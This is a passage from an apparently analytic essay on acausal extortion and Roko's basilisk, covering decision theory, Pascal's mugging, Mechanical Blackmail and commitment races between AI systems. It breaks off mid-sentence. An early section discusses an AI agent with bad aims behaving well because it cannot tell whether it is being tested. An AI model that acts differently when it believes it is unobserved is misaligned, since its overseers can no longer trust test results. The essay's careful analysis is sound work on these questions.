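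The same mathematics also allows unfair outcomes. Any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it can guarantee itself can be an equilibrium, so when players divide $10, a split of $9 and $1 qualifies, as does an equal split. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) finds a similar range of outcomes for programs that simulate each other in two-player games. But joint simulation requires a player to hand its decision to an agent that others can simulate, which is unlikely to happen without the player's consent. An acausal threatener cannot ask for that consent, and its target has no reason to give it.

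Simulation is powerful when one side has the other's program, because it can run the program many times. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) considers an agent that a simulator tests several times and deploys only if it behaves well every time. An agent that misbehaves 10% of the time has a 12% chance of passing 20 tests and about a 0.5% chance of passing 50. Even an agent with bad aims does best to behave well most of the time, because it cannot remember earlier rounds or be sure that it is not in a test. The simulator can decline to deploy an agent that fails, so it does not face the threatener's problem of harm that comes too late. The result shows that anyone who has a copy of an AI system may be able to model it accurately with little effort, but it gives no reason to think that distant agents have copies of one another, or of any person.

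### Similar reasoning without a model

Some cooperation may not require simulation or proof. Oesterheld wrote the founding paper on evidential cooperation in large worlds, the idea that people have reason to benefit distant agents who reason as they do. If one such agent's decision to cooperate is evidence that the others will cooperate, none of them has to model any specific agent. Proponents distinguish this from acausal trade, in which each side acts on the condition that the other does something in return.

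The threatener's rule applies to each threatener separately, so tiny links to a great many threateners do not add up the way weak links between many agents can in Hofstadter's game. If no threatener can expect sincerity to make enough difference to what the target does, none has a motive to punish, however many there are. For the links to add up, the threateners would also all have to want the same thing.

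Similarity alone also tends to work against extortion. Suppose a target and a distant threatener reason alike, so that if one finds the case for acausal threats convincing, the other probably does too. Suppose also that the threatener has no model of the target and so cannot treat compliance and refusal differently. The threatener might then punish with probability 60% if the target accepts the case and complies, and 40% if the target rejects it and refuses. Refusing lowers the chance of harm, so the gap in the target's rule is negative and the target should refuse even under EDT. A threat gains force only if the threatener also finds out what this target does and spares it for complying.

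How similar the agents must be is disputed. FDT has no clear formal definition, so nobody knows whether the logical connection it relies on extends from exact copies to agents that are only similar. Under EDT, the link can also disappear when one agent learns what the other did. Proponents of evidential cooperation note that an agent who already knows everything a person did may see nothing left to influence. Similarly, once a threatener that follows EDT learns that its target refused, harming the target is no longer evidence that the target complied, so the threatener would carry out the threat only if it followed an updateless policy.

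## Whether opposed threats cancel out

Even a threatener that predicted its target perfectly would gain nothing unless the target knew which act counted as complying. Skeptics base two arguments on this. According to the opposite-threat argument, a target who can imagine an agent that punishes refusal can just as easily imagine one that punishes compliance, so the two threats cancel and the target can ignore both. According to the unknown-demand argument, a target who has received no message can't tell what a real threatener would want, so it has no way to comply.

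### The many-gods objection

The opposite-threat argument comes from a dispute about religion. In the seventeenth century, the French mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that a person who is unsure whether God exists should believe. A believer gives up something finite, and the reward if God exists is infinite, so any chance above zero makes belief the better bet. The many-gods objection is that the same reasoning supports believing in any other god who rewards his followers. It also supports not believing, since there could be a god who rewards only unbelievers, whom Yudkowsky calls "Professor God" in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). The anthropologist Beth Singler wrote *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* partly to examine what Roko's argument owes to older religious reasoning.

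The objection is unusually strong when the stakes are infinite. Suppose someone puts the chance of a god who rewards believers at 10% and the chance of one who rewards unbelievers at 0.001%. The expected reward is infinite either way, and ordinary arithmetic does not make one infinity larger than the other, so the ten-thousandfold difference in probability does not affect the comparison. Some defenders of the wager reply that one should then pursue the likelier reward. Yudkowsky was more interested in enormous but finite stakes. These cancel only if the probabilities match exactly, and he doubted that they would.

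### Pascal's mugging

In Yudkowsky's example, a stranger says that unless he is given five dollars, he will use powers from outside the known universe to harm a vast number of people. The universe has too few atoms to write the number out in full, but a short formula specifies it. That causes trouble for a common formal version of Occam's razor, which halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit needed to describe it. A thousand extra bits reduce the probability by a factor of about 10^301, yet far fewer bits can increase the number of people harmed by a much larger factor. An AI system that calculated this way would base every decision on tiny differences between tiny probabilities. Yudkowsky had no solution that satisfied him.

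One commenter asked why keeping the money should make the harm more likely rather than less, since the two possibilities seemed to cancel. Another answered that the stranger had said it would, and that people keep their word more often than chance. A third replied that if the stranger really had such powers, generalizations about ordinary people would not apply to him, and if he did not, he was lying to get money.

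*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) replaces the threat with an offer. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can and will deliver at one in 10 quadrillion, so the offer is worth 100 happy days to him on average. The wallet is worth only one, so he hands it over.

Pascal never considers that a being with the same powers might punish anyone who pays. A commenter on LessWrong argued that he should find this at least as likely as the reward. If the two chances were equal and the punishment as large as the reward, they would cancel out, and paying would only lose Pascal his wallet. But the match would have to be close, because paying would still be worthwhile if he thought the punishment just over 1% less likely than the reward.

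The economist Robin Hanson suggested another answer, which Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* calls a leverage penalty: the more people whose fate would depend on one person's choice, the less likely it is that anyone is in that position. Yudkowsky objected that such a penalty could rule out a claim even when the evidence for it was good. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), he describes someone whose starting probability is so low that they still disbelieve the stranger after he has visibly demonstrated his powers. The penalty has limited bearing on acausal extortion because the harm would fall on the target. It does give some reason to doubt that one person's help would make much difference to whether a powerful AI system ever exists.

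*Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* (2010) points out that a policy of ignoring threats deals with Yudkowsky's version but not with Bostrom's, because Bostrom's mugger makes an offer. A more important point for acausal extortion is that both muggers speak to their victims. Their words are poor evidence, but they identify the demand and give some reason to connect the outcome with paying. An acausal threatener says nothing, so anyone who thinks that the threats don't cancel needs some other reason to think so.

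### How close the match must be

Write x for the target's credence in the threat, meaning the probability it assigns to it, and y for its credence in an opposite threat that would do the same harm to those who comply. If the harm is H and complying costs D, complying makes sense only if

(x − y) × H > D.

This is the target's earlier rule, with the two credences replacing the chances of harm after refusing and after complying. In the table's examples, the harm is 1,000,000 and the loss from complying is 1.

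| Credence in the threat | Credence in the opposite threat | Expected harm avoided by complying | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 in a million | 1,000 in a million | 0 | Refuse |
| 1,000 in a million | 999.5 in a million | 0.5 | Refuse |
| 1,000 in a million | 900 in a million | 100 | Comply |
| 1.5 in a million | 1 in a million | 0.5 | Refuse |
| 1.5 in a million | 0 | 1.5 | Comply |

If the threatened harm is finite but can be arbitrarily large, opposed threats cancel out only when the target gives them exactly equal credence, because a large enough harm makes any difference decisive. If the harm is a million times the cost of complying, the difference has to exceed one in a million to justify complying. The skeptic's standard is still demanding, since a target with a credence of one in a thousand in the threat would need a credence in the opposite threat at least 99.9% as high,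 and nobody can compare such possibilities that finely. Finding the two threats equally easy to imagine doesn't show that they are equally likely.

However, the skeptic often doesn't need opposed threats to cancel out. If the target's credence in the threat is below one in a million, it should refuse even if it has never thought of an opposite threat. A larger demand raises that threshold, so cancellation matters mainly for small demands backed by very large harms.

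Rewards could also offset threats, since an agent that would reward refusal has the same effect as one that would punish compliance. One forum participant argued that for every threatener there might be an equally likely benefactor, but the worried user thought threateners were more likely. Another participant suggested the opposite, because agents that like people would benefit from running simulations of them, while an extorter would rather use the resources for something else.

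### A demand nobody has stated

The unknown-demand argument does not require inventing an opposite threatener. Suppose a target thinks there is a 1% chance that some threatener cares which of two acts the target chooses, and that such a threatener wants the first act with probability s. Choosing the first act rather than the second then lowers the chance of harm by 1% × (2s − 1). With the same harm and cost as before, complying is worthwhile only if s exceeds 50.005%, so the target should comply at 50.01% and refuse at 50.001%.

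In the forum question *is acausal extortion possible*, the questioner accepted that the demand might be anything, even a choice between two flavors of ice cream, if a long chain of events led from that choice to something a distant agent valued. Another agent might want the other flavor. Unlike the skeptics, the questioner thought this many-gods objection seemed to make the situation worse, because if both agents punish those who disobey, the target will be harmed whichever flavor it picks. The questioner also feared that merely understanding how acausal threats are supposed to work might put a person at risk.

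If opposed threats cancel out, the target has no reason to prefer one act to the other, though some chance of harm may remain. The unknown-demand argument goes further because it also removes the threatener's motive, unless the agent harms people for its own reasons. An agent that wants one flavor chosen gains nothing by punishing people who could not have known this. A participant made roughly this reply, asking how it could be rational to threaten someone who does not know what the threatener wants. Understanding the general idea of an acausal threat does not tell the target what a particular agent demands.

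The same participant said that a threatener would need targets who had thought of it in enough detail to know its values, but who had not noticed that other agents with different values might be making demands too. The questioner replied that acausal traders could divide their efforts among many partners, giving more to those more likely to exist. That works for trade, where a favor for one partner need not harm another, but not when one threatener would punish an act that another demands.

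Another participant argued that some agents might do harm, others good and others nothing, and that counting the three kinds equally made the chance of a good or neutral outcome two thirds. Nothing justifies counting them equally. The participant later came close to admitting this, writing that it would be a guess to say either that one kind is more common than the others or that all are equally common, and advised against acting on scenarios about which people know nothing.

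### Would any AI want to have existed?

Critics of the cancellation argument say that people do know something about what a future AI system would demand. Whatever its goal, a system can usually pursue that goal better if it exists, so it would predictably prefer that people had helped to bring it about. On this view, an agent that punishes people for not helping it is more likely than one that punishes them for helping. The questioner similarly argued that distant agents in general probably share some intermediate aims, so their demands would not be random.

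One respondent objected that something that doesn't exist can't want to exist, but the argument requires only a preference that the system would have once it existed. A better reply is to ask which system is meant. If several systems could be built, helping one makes the others less likely to be built, so each of the others would have a reason to want people not to help it. The worried user answered that exact opposites are rare. If one system wants to fill space with a certain kind of object, the user argued, a system with exactly the reverse goal would be more complicated and so less likely. But two systems are rivals if only one of them can be built, even if their goals are not opposites.

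The worried user also thought a slightly different version of a system might regard the original as nearly the same being, just as a person who loses one brain cell remains the same person. Such versions might share an interest in people's help, but systems built by other people for other purposes would not share it. One participant guessed that systems with roughly human values might be the largest group, because attempts to give AI human values would partly succeed and the failures would lead to many different goals. If 30% of possible systems had roughly human values and the remaining 70% were spread evenly over 100 unrelated goals, each of those goals would account for 0.7%.

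The target would also have to know which acts help which system. Someone who tries to speed up one project may help its competitor instead, or provoke restrictions that delay both. So even if every possible system wanted to exist, the target might have little idea what any of them would want done. Wanting to exist also doesn't amount to making a threat, because a system can be glad that people helped it without being disposed to harm those who did not.

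### Fame as a focal point

The other proposed asymmetry is that one version of the threat is better known. Many people have read about Roko's argument and few about its opposite, so the worried user suggested that the familiar version might be a focal point, like the Eiffel Tower for two people who need to meet in Paris but haven't agreed on a place. A threatener who wanted targets to recognize its demand might choose the familiar version.

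A forum participant replied that an idea's fame among people has very little effect on which AI system they eventually build. The participant added that nobody knows what advanced systems would regard as a focal point, if they have one. The worried user accepted the first point but thought the idea's fame might still influence what a system decided to do once built.

The Eiffel Tower works as a meeting point because both people want to end up in the same place. A target of extortion does not want to coordinate with the threatener, since it is better off if the threatener cannot rely on it to recognize the demand. The rejection of Roko's argument is also well known, and most people who gave an opinion on the argument in the 2016 LessWrong survey rejected it. A threatener that picked Roko's version would be addressing the people most likely to have heard why they should ignore it.

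### The case that the threat works on people

The worried user later collected these replies and answered them in the April 2026 post arguing that the threat may work on people. The post uses a broader version of Roko's scenario, in which the AI's goal is not humane and the AI wants to exist simply because that goal requires it. The user gives two reasons why such a threat differs from a mugging. The threatener is something people might build on this planet within decades, rather than a magical being, and its existence would be causally connected to what people do now.

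These are good reasons for giving the AI's existence a much higher probability than the mugger's powers. But the formula depends on the probability that the AI would punish refusal minus the probability that something would punish compliance, and expecting advanced AI raises both probabilities. If credence in the threat rises from one in a billion to one in a thousand and credence in the opposite threat rises too, the target still has to estimate the difference.

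The post argues that competing systems that follow theories like FDT should be able to cooperate instead of issuing conflicting demands, because those theories were developed largely to solve coordination problems. This may be true, but it doesn't establish what the systems would agree on. They might agree not to make threats at all, which would save them the resources that punishment uses.

The post also treats the number of people the idea disturbs as evidence that it influences people. Yet it concedes that just as many people may have resolved not to comply, in which case the two groups' responses together do not favor the threat. People can also be disturbed without complying, and the 2016 survey suggests that the worry is usually brief.

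Finally, the post argues that none of the skeptics' arguments is conclusive and that a sufficiently terrible harm outweighs everything else even at a very low probability. A participant replied that the harm must also be likely enough. Another weakness is that the post's argument applies equally to opposite threats. If the harm is so great that the drawbacks of complying no longer matter, the decision depends only on whether x is greater than y, and increasing the harm gives no information about that.

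The same participant proposed a more rigorous approach, which was to write a program that comes to believe a distant agent is threatening it, then check each step of its reasoning. The checks would include whether the program had good reason to believe that the other agent existed and to give it so much weight among all the possible agents. Neither the worried user nor anyone else in the discussion had done this.

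### The sign of a small imbalance

The worried user's most direct answer to cancellation was that a simple threat still seemed likelier than a threat against those who obey it. Occam's razor supports this for any one counter-threat, which is more complicated because its description has to include the original. Suppose the original takes 10 bits to describe, for a probability of 1 in 1,024, and a counter-threat takes 12, for 1 in 4,096. The original is then four times as likely. But four different counter-threats of that length would balance it, five would outweigh it, and nobody has a way to count how many there are.

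Skeptics conclude that people cannot know whether such small imbalances favor compliance or refusal. The worried user objected that uncertainty is not the same as balance, which is correct but does not by itself justify complying. Someone who is completely unsure of the direction should treat the expected imbalance as zero, but a slight lean makes it nonzero. Suppose a person thinks the imbalance is one in 100,000 in one direction or the other, and is 51% confident that it favors compliance. The expected imbalance is then 2% of one in 100,000, or one in five million, which is too small to justify complying when the threatened harm is a million times as bad as complying. To justify it, their confidence would have to exceed 55%.

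People are also likely to be overconfident here. One participant compared a future superintelligence to a civilization that is millions of years old and has overturned its basic concepts several times, and said hardly anyone could make confident claims about such a civilization. They recommended relying on common sense when an abstract argument is compelling but hard to evaluate, especially if the person considering it is anxious. The worried user replied that common opinion is often wrong about matters outside ordinary human experience.

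A person can allow for errors in their own estimate without relying on common opinion. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) continues Bostrom's dialogue with a friend who advises Pascal to consider that he may be mistaken about his expected utilities, and the two discuss how far this would help him avoid later muggings. One can make the same allowance when estimating an imbalance between threats. Suppose someone estimates the imbalance at one in a thousand, and their estimates on such subjects are typically off by about that much. If they think that true imbalances are typically around one in a million and equally likely to go either way, the corrected estimate is about one in a billion (assuming that both the errors and the imbalances follow bell curves), and they should refuse. If they think that true imbalances are typically as large as one in a thousand, the corrected estimate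 is one in 2,000, and by the formula they should comply with a small enough demand.

Recognizing that one's own reasoning is unreliable therefore lowers the estimated imbalance between opposed threats, but does not show that they cancel out. The answer depends on how large one expects real imbalances to be before looking at any particular argument, and the evidence for large ones is poor. A demand has to be identifiable and more likely than its opposites, and the reasons to think any demand meets these conditions come from broad speculation about systems that nobody has built.

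### Counter-threats that compliance attracts

The formula treats the credences as fixed, whatever kind of target is using it. One forum participant argued that they are not fixed, because giving in to the agents most inclined to extort encourages others to make counter-threats. The participant compared this to the tribute that English kings paid to Viking raiders, which encouraged them to return. A commenter under *Pascal's Mugging* had made a similar objection to paying the stranger, arguing that if he took such threats seriously, anyone could control him by mentioning a large enough number, and once word got around he would have no acceptable options left.

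Suppose that agents A and B want opposite things from a target who responds to threats. The target thinks there is a 2 in 1,000 chance that A would punish it for refusing A's demand, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that B would punish it for complying. If punishment means a loss of 1,000,000 and complying means a loss of 1, the target does better to comply with A, but it still expects to lose 1,001, nearly all of it because of B. If the target had been known to ignore threats, neither agent would have had much reason to make one. If the chance that A would punish refusal were then only 1 in 10,000, the target would expect to lose 100 by refusing.

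The worried user conceded that many possible systems would have a motive to punish people who gave in. The April 2026 post also accepts that giving in to one threat might leave a person more exposed to other threats and strengthen the reasoning behind the first, but says that ignoring a real threat would be worse.

The strength of this argument depends on whether threateners consider the target's general disposition. If A and B made the same threats whatever kind of target they faced, the target would lose 2,000 on average by refusing and 1,001 by complying. Agents that punish out of spite, or because their makers programmed them to, could behave this way. An agent that weighs the consequences of its threats would have no reason to threaten a target it expected to refuse, and the ability that would let it tell who had complied should also help it predict who would refuse.

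## Whether a target can simply refuse

If a threatener can foresee a refusal, it gains nothing by making the threat. Alice would spend $500 to press her button and receive no money, so if she can tell that Bob would refuse, she does better to leave him alone. Whether Alice gains from extortion therefore depends partly on whether Bob is the kind of target who refuses.

Yudkowsky relied on this argument in his 2010 comment that agents could accept beneficial acausal trades and ignore blackmail. He called the conclusion obvious but admitted nobody had proved it formally. He also suggested that an AI system with humane goals could protect targets who give in by cancelling the effects of whatever they did in response to a real threat. If Bob paid Alice $1,000 and the system then made her $1,000 poorer, she would have no motive to threaten him, even if she knew he would pay.

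Paying once also invites further demands. Suppose each time Bob pays $1,000, there is an 80% chance of another demand for the same amount. He pays $5,000 on average before the demands stop. At 90% he pays $10,000, which is as much as Alice's button would have destroyed. A distant threatener can't watch him pay, but if it can predict him it doesn't need to, and any other threatener with the same ability will make the same prediction.

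A policy of accepting trades and refusing threats also requires the target to tell them apart. According to *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”*, a forum post, the advice to ignore blackmail relies mostly on intuition to decide which cases count as blackmail. Suppose one agent does something every year that costs it 2 units and is worth 5 to another, and now says it will stop unless the other pays it 3 units a year. If the default is that the service continues, this is a threat. If the default is that each agent pursues its own ends, it is an offer of trade, and refusing would lose the second agent 2 units a year. The post tentatively suggests that the default is the course on which agents spend fewer resources just to influence each other. By that standard the agent is offering a trade, because stopping saves it 2 units, while Alice is making a threat, because she would spend $500 on something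 she doesn't want for its own sake. Acausal extortion usually counts as a threat by the same standard.

### Mechanical Blackmail

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) applies FDT to Mechanical Blackmail, a problem Soares had devised with Benja Fallenstein. A threatener has information whose publication would cost her and the target $1,000,000 each. She has written a program that, once started, will publish the information unless the target pays $1,000 within 24 hours, and she cannot stop it herself. She predicts the target perfectly and runs the program only if she expects the target to pay. The target then gets a letter explaining the situation.

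Followers of CDT and EDT pay, because by then they are choosing between losing $1,000 and losing $1,000,000. The threatener can foresee this, so she runs the program. Followers of either theory would gladly have paid beforehand for a way to bind themselves to refuse.

A follower of FDT asks what would happen if its decision procedure led to a refusal. The threatener predicts perfectly, so it would have foreseen the refusal and never run the program. Refusing therefore loses the target nothing, while paying loses it $1,000. The target would refuse even with the letter in its hand, so the letter never comes.

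Yudkowsky and Soares then consider a threatener who makes mistakes. If she wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of refusers, a policy of refusing loses $900 on average (0.0009 × $1,000,000), which is still less than the $1,000 that a policy of paying always loses. They add that a follower of FDT would pay if the error rate were 0.011%. This looks like a slip for 0.11%, because refusing would lose only $110 on average at 0.011%, but $1,100 at 0.11%.

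Their calculation assumes that the threatener never overlooks a target who would pay. Suppose instead that she is right with probability p about payers and refusers alike. Write H for the harm and D for the demand. A payer loses D with probability p, and a refuser loses H with probability 1 − p. Refusing is the better policy only if

p > H / (H + D).

| Example | Demand | Harm | Accuracy needed for refusing to be better |
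|---|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob | $1,000 | $10,000 | 90.9% |
| Mechanical Blackmail | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 99.9% |
| Trivial demand, very large harm | $1 | $1,000,000 | 99.9999% |

A policy of refusal works best against large demands. When a threatener asks for very little and threatens a great deal, even a small chance that it misjudges the target makes complying the better policy.

Whether a threat is worth making also depends on what the threatener loses if the target refuses. In Mechanical Blackmail she loses $1,000,000 if the target doesn't pay, so running the program is worthwhile only if she is more than 99.9% sure of payment. If half of all targets would pay and her forecasts were right 99% of the time, she would do best to threaten nobody. Alice, who risks $500, needs to be only a little more than one-third sure. Targets therefore have the most to fear from threats that the threatener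 loses little by carrying out.

Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a demand that works on followers of EDT without any threat. A target hears a rumor that its house has $1,000,000 of hidden damage. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumor is true, and sends a letter asking for $1,000 only if the rumor is false and the target will pay, or the rumor is true and the target will refuse. Once the letter arrives, paying would prove that the house is sound, so a follower of EDT pays, even though the payment does nothing for the house. If the rumor has a 1% chance of being true, refusers lose $10,000 on average, and payers lose another $990 in payments. Followers of CDT and FDT refuse. The trick only works if the target can trust the letter, and an agent without contact can't send one.

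### Schwarz's objection

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects to the theory with the case of someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people but not infallible, and the victim is certain never to face such a situation again. Schwarz thinks the victim should obviously pay. People who refuse are rarely blackmailed, but that makes no difference to someone who already has been: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

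Defenders of FDT reply that the blackmailer's forecast was about what the target would do once the demand arrived. Someone who intends to refuse but then gives in has a policy of paying, and an accurate blackmailer would have predicted that. If a million refusers and a million payers face Mechanical Blackmail with an error rate of 0.09%, the blackmailer runs the program against 900 of the refusers. Those 900 lose $1,000,000 each, so refusers lose $900 on average, while every payer loses $1,000. Schwarz's objection is about the 900, each of whom would have saved $999,000 by paying, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares consider all million refusers.

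Schwarz accepts that selfish followers of FDT often do better on average across a population. He thinks a fairer test is which theory gives better results over a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the agents came to face them. He also admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

The disagreement is narrower than it appears from his example. If ruin amounts to a loss of $1,000,000, refusing to pay $1 is the better policy only if the blackmailer misjudges fewer than one refuser in a million. If the blackmailer misjudges one refuser in 10,000, refusing loses $100 on average, and a follower of FDT would also pay.

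One forum user defended refusing differently, arguing that someone who seems to be facing blackmail might be only the version of themselves imagined in the blackmailer's forecast, and that by refusing, this version keeps the real person from ever being blackmailed. Schwarz answered that he was sure he was the real version, and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical. Another participant pointed out that a blackmailer might predict someone's choice from their body language, without simulating anybody. If there were a conscious simulation that cared about the real person, even CDT could recommend refusing. This is unlikely in Mechanical Blackmail, though, because a target who expects its counterpart to pay would have to be more than 99.9% sure of being the simulation. Refusing would save the counterpart $1,000 if the target were simulated, but lose the target $999,000 if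 it were real.

Both sides agree that committing in advance makes sense for agents who can do it. In a post on Newcomb's problem, Schwarz calls it uncontroversial that people who can bind themselves to taking one box before the prediction should do so, but he thinks their later selves would then be carrying out a plan instead of making a decision. He also suggests that another way to build an agent that refuses is to change what it cares about. If giving in would hurt Bob's pride by more than the equivalent of $9,000, CDT tells him to refuse, and Alice can foresee this as easily as she could foresee an FDT follower's refusal. In Mechanical Blackmail, the harm to his pride would have to be equivalent to more than $999,000.

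Schwarz's objection also does not support acausal extortion. His victim should pay because paying stops the harm, but a target who has no contact with the extorter can't stop the harm by complying, so a follower of CDT would ignore the threat. The target also never receives a demand and is still wondering whether any threat exists, which is much the same position as that of someone choosing a policy in advance.

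### Whether the skeptical arguments fit together

Skeptics often argue both that a threatener couldn't predict people well and that it would foresee their refusal. With a harm 1,000 times the demand, as in Mechanical Blackmail, there is a wide range of accuracies at which neither claim protects the target. If the threat is certainly real, an accuracy of 50.05% makes complying worthwhile under the target's decision rule, but refusing is the better policy only above 99.9%. A threatener that is right 90% of the time is accurate enough for its threat to matter but too inaccurate for refusal to be a good defense.

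The two arguments are consistent if they apply to different cases. A threatener's ability to foresee a refusal before making a threat is different from its ability to find out about the refusal afterwards, and both differ from the target's ability to tell a real threat from a bluff. The table assumes a threatener that calculates and a target that refuses.

| The threatener | Target can tell a real threat from a bluff | Target can't tell |
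|---|---|---|
| Foresees the refusal | Gains nothing by threatening | Gains nothing by threatening |
| Doesn't foresee the refusal but learns of it later | May threaten and carry out the harm | Does better to bluff |
| Never learns of the refusal | Can't make the harm depend on it | Can't make the harm depend on it |

A threatener is also in a weak position if a forecast is its only information about what its targets did. If it threatens only those it expects to comply, it will never find a refusal to punish. It needs a second source of information, such as surviving records. In Mechanical Blackmail, the program provides this by stopping only when the money arrives.

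People are in the right-hand column because they can't tell a real threat from a bluff, and this inability rescues the skeptical case. A person doesn't need to know how accurate the threatener is, because a calculating threatener has no reason to carry out the harm in any row of that column. An argument for refusing that relied only on the threatener's accuracy would not cover the middle row.

The exception is a target that can read the threatener but can't be read by it. One would expect the reverse between a human and a superintelligence. The exception could arise between two AI systems if one has published its program and the other has not, or if one commits itself before examining the other, as in Kokotajlo's commitment races.

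Refusal can also deter threateners that predict individuals badly, if they know roughly how many targets refuse. If Alice can't tell targets apart at all, threatening them is worthwhile only if more than a third would pay. If she judges each target correctly 80% of the time and threatens only those she expects to pay, it is worthwhile only if more than about 11% of all targets would pay. One refusal hardly changes the share of targets who pay, so a follower of CDT might leave it to others to refuse. A follower of FDT that thinks many targets reason as it does would count their refusals along with its own.

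### Whether people can keep to a refusal

Choosing a policy of refusal is easier than keeping to it. The forum post *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* argues that people can adopt FDT's recommendations without its account of rational choice by making one general commitment to do whatever it would have been good to commit to in advance. In its example, a near-perfect predictor threatens to release an embarrassing secret unless the target pays $100. Making the threat has a small cost, so the predictor makes it only if it expects payment, and everyone agrees that a target who can commit beforehand to refusing should do so.

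The post treats such commitments as psychologically ordinary. Someone who resolves in the evening to get up early often does, even if they don't feel like it in the morning. The post calls it an empirical question whether a resolution would hold when a great deal is at stake, and offers no evidence either way.

Resolve doesn't have to be perfect. If Alice knows that Bob will refuse 70% of the time, she loses $50 on average by threatening him. In Mechanical Blackmail, a target that refuses just once in 500 times deters the threatener, who would gain $998 on average from payments and lose $2,000 from refusals. But if the threatener stands to gain 1,000,000 and would lose only 1 by carrying out the harm, the target would have to refuse more than 99.9999% of the time. No human resolve is that reliable, so people facing such a threat depend more on the bluffing argument than on their own resolve.

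Someone who has already worried about acausal threats can still refuse them, because an accurate threatener predicts what the person will finally do. Earlier doubts matter only if they change the final choice. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a follower of FDT needs no commitment in advance, because it can adopt the best disposition when it faces the choice. A follower of CDT would say that a commitment made today can't alter a forecast made yesterday, but would also see no reason to comply with a distant threatener.

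*reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* adds that nobody has been predicting people's earlier selves accurately enough for the date of their commitment to matter. A target could lose the option of refusing only by discovering that a particular threatener had already bound itself to do harm whatever the target's policy was. Reading or worrying about the general idea is not such a discovery. A person who was once inclined to comply can still decide to refuse.

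### Threateners that ignore refusal

A policy of refusal doesn't deter spiteful or pre-programmed agents that threaten payers and refusers alike. Suppose such agents make a share u of the threats a payer would face. A payer loses D to every threat, while a refuser faces only the threats from these agents but loses H each time. Refusing is therefore better only if u is below D / H, which is 10% in Bob's case and 0.1% in Mechanical Blackmail. If u were 5%, Bob should still refuse, but the target in Mechanical Blackmail should pay.

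A target might try to refuse all threateners except those that refusal can't influence. Calculating threateners would then have a reason to imitate the unresponsive ones. If enough of them did, so few of the seemingly unresponsive threateners would be truly unresponsive that the target would do better to refuse them all. This argument depends on the imitators responding to what they expect targets to do.

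Logic alone also does not settle whether the threatener or the target has to adapt, as Baumann's case of two perfect simulators illustrated. Bob needs Alice to have considered, before she committed herself, how targets like him would respond.

### Committing before simulating the other side

The April 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* also proposes that an AI system should settle its own commitments before it simulates any other agent. It would commit never to give in to a threat, and to answer any harm by doing half as much harm to the aggressor. If Bob made this commitment, pressing the button would cost Alice $5,500 instead of $500, and her threat would be worth making only if she were about 85% sure he would pay. Once she saw his commitment, she would have no reason to threaten him.

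The proposal assumes that an agent need not rush its decision. The agent has to commit before it reads the other side's commitment, and before it has used so much computing power on the decision that others can no longer model it. The post's author thought neither deadline would force a capable system to act rashly. A person who can't simulate a distant agent in any detail is far from the first deadline.

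Two systems that both commit without looking may still make incompatible demands, and the post addresses this with the example of dividing a pie. Suppose each commits to taking 51%. Each then destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49%, plus another half point of the other's share for every point its own share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%. Without the second penalty, an agent could claim 70% at no risk, hoping that the other had asked for only 30%.

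But the losses grow quickly. Under the same rules, two agents that each claim 55% end up with 35% each, and two that each claim 60% end up with 20% each. The author expected superintelligent agents to guess each other's claims well enough to keep the overlap small.

On April 13 the author gave the solution a 75% chance of working. The doubt was that an agent might accidentally imagine the other side accurately enough to come under its influence before committing. Three days later the author reported a potentially fatal flaw. An agent that refuses all ultimatums could make an exception for any agent that bound itself to an ultimatum without knowing about the exception. Yielding to such agents would avoid a damaging conflict, and it would not encourage others to do the same, since an agent that knew of the exception would not qualify. But if targets reason this way, an agent that commits blindly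 to an extreme demand gets what it wants, and the race to commit first may return.

The exception resembles Schwarz's advice to pay once the threat is real, but a follower of FDT could accept the reason for giving in here. Refusing is supposed to be worthwhile because it influences what threateners do, and these agents made their commitments regardless of whether their targets would refuse.

Another participant had suggested that refusal could stay effective because refusing an immovable agent punishes the earlier decision to become immovable, or to create such an agent, and so can make such decisions rarer. If most immovable agents came about through such a ploy, targets would learn to suspect all of them. The post's author thought that this might be a better model than the original one, but was unsure whether a target could influence minds too simple to simulate it. The author suggested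 that it might, if even a complex agent's decisions come from simpler algorithms that other minds can imagine. The author still thought that the proposal might keep a small overlap between commitments from growing into a disaster, but no longer claimed that committing first makes acausal influence easy to resist.

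## Whether "very unlikely" amounts to "negligible"

A skeptic can admit that none of the objections to acausal extortion is conclusive and still call the risk negligible. A threat requires five conditions to hold at once, from the target's ability to model the threatener to its willingness to give in. If each independently had a probability of 1 in 100, the probability of all five would be 1 in 10^10.

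### Multiplying the conditions

Yudkowsky has criticized estimates of this form, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. He says in the blog post *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that people have to estimate the probability of each stage on the assumption that all the earlier stages have already happened. He thought the forecaster Nate Silver had probably not done this when he estimated Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican nomination in 2016. Silver seems to have judged the later contests by his original view of Trump, although early victories would have given him reason to revise it. Similarly, anyone who learned that a person could tell a sincere threatener from a bluffer would have to raise their estimate of how well that person could identify the demand.

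In a passage titled *the multiple stage fallacy* on the Effective Altruism Forum, Yudkowsky also warned that people often overlook other routes to the same result. For instance, a spiteful threatener doesn't need to gain anything from carrying out the threat. If one threatener in ten would harm refusers out of spite, and the other four conditions stayed at 1 in 100, this route alone would have a probability of 1 in 10^9, ten times the original figure.

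### One mistake behind several objections

The conditions are linked because the objections to them share assumptions. If people know almost nothing about distant agents, they can't model a threatener, tell whether it is bluffing or identify its demand. Some objections also assume causal decision theory. A follower of that theory sees no point in punishing after the fact and no benefit in complying with a distant threatener, so someone who gives it up loses both arguments.

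Suppose a skeptic puts each condition at 1 in 100 but allows a 1 in 1,000 chance that a common assumption is badly wrong, in which case each condition has a probability of one half. All five would then hold with a probability of 1 in 32. The total is

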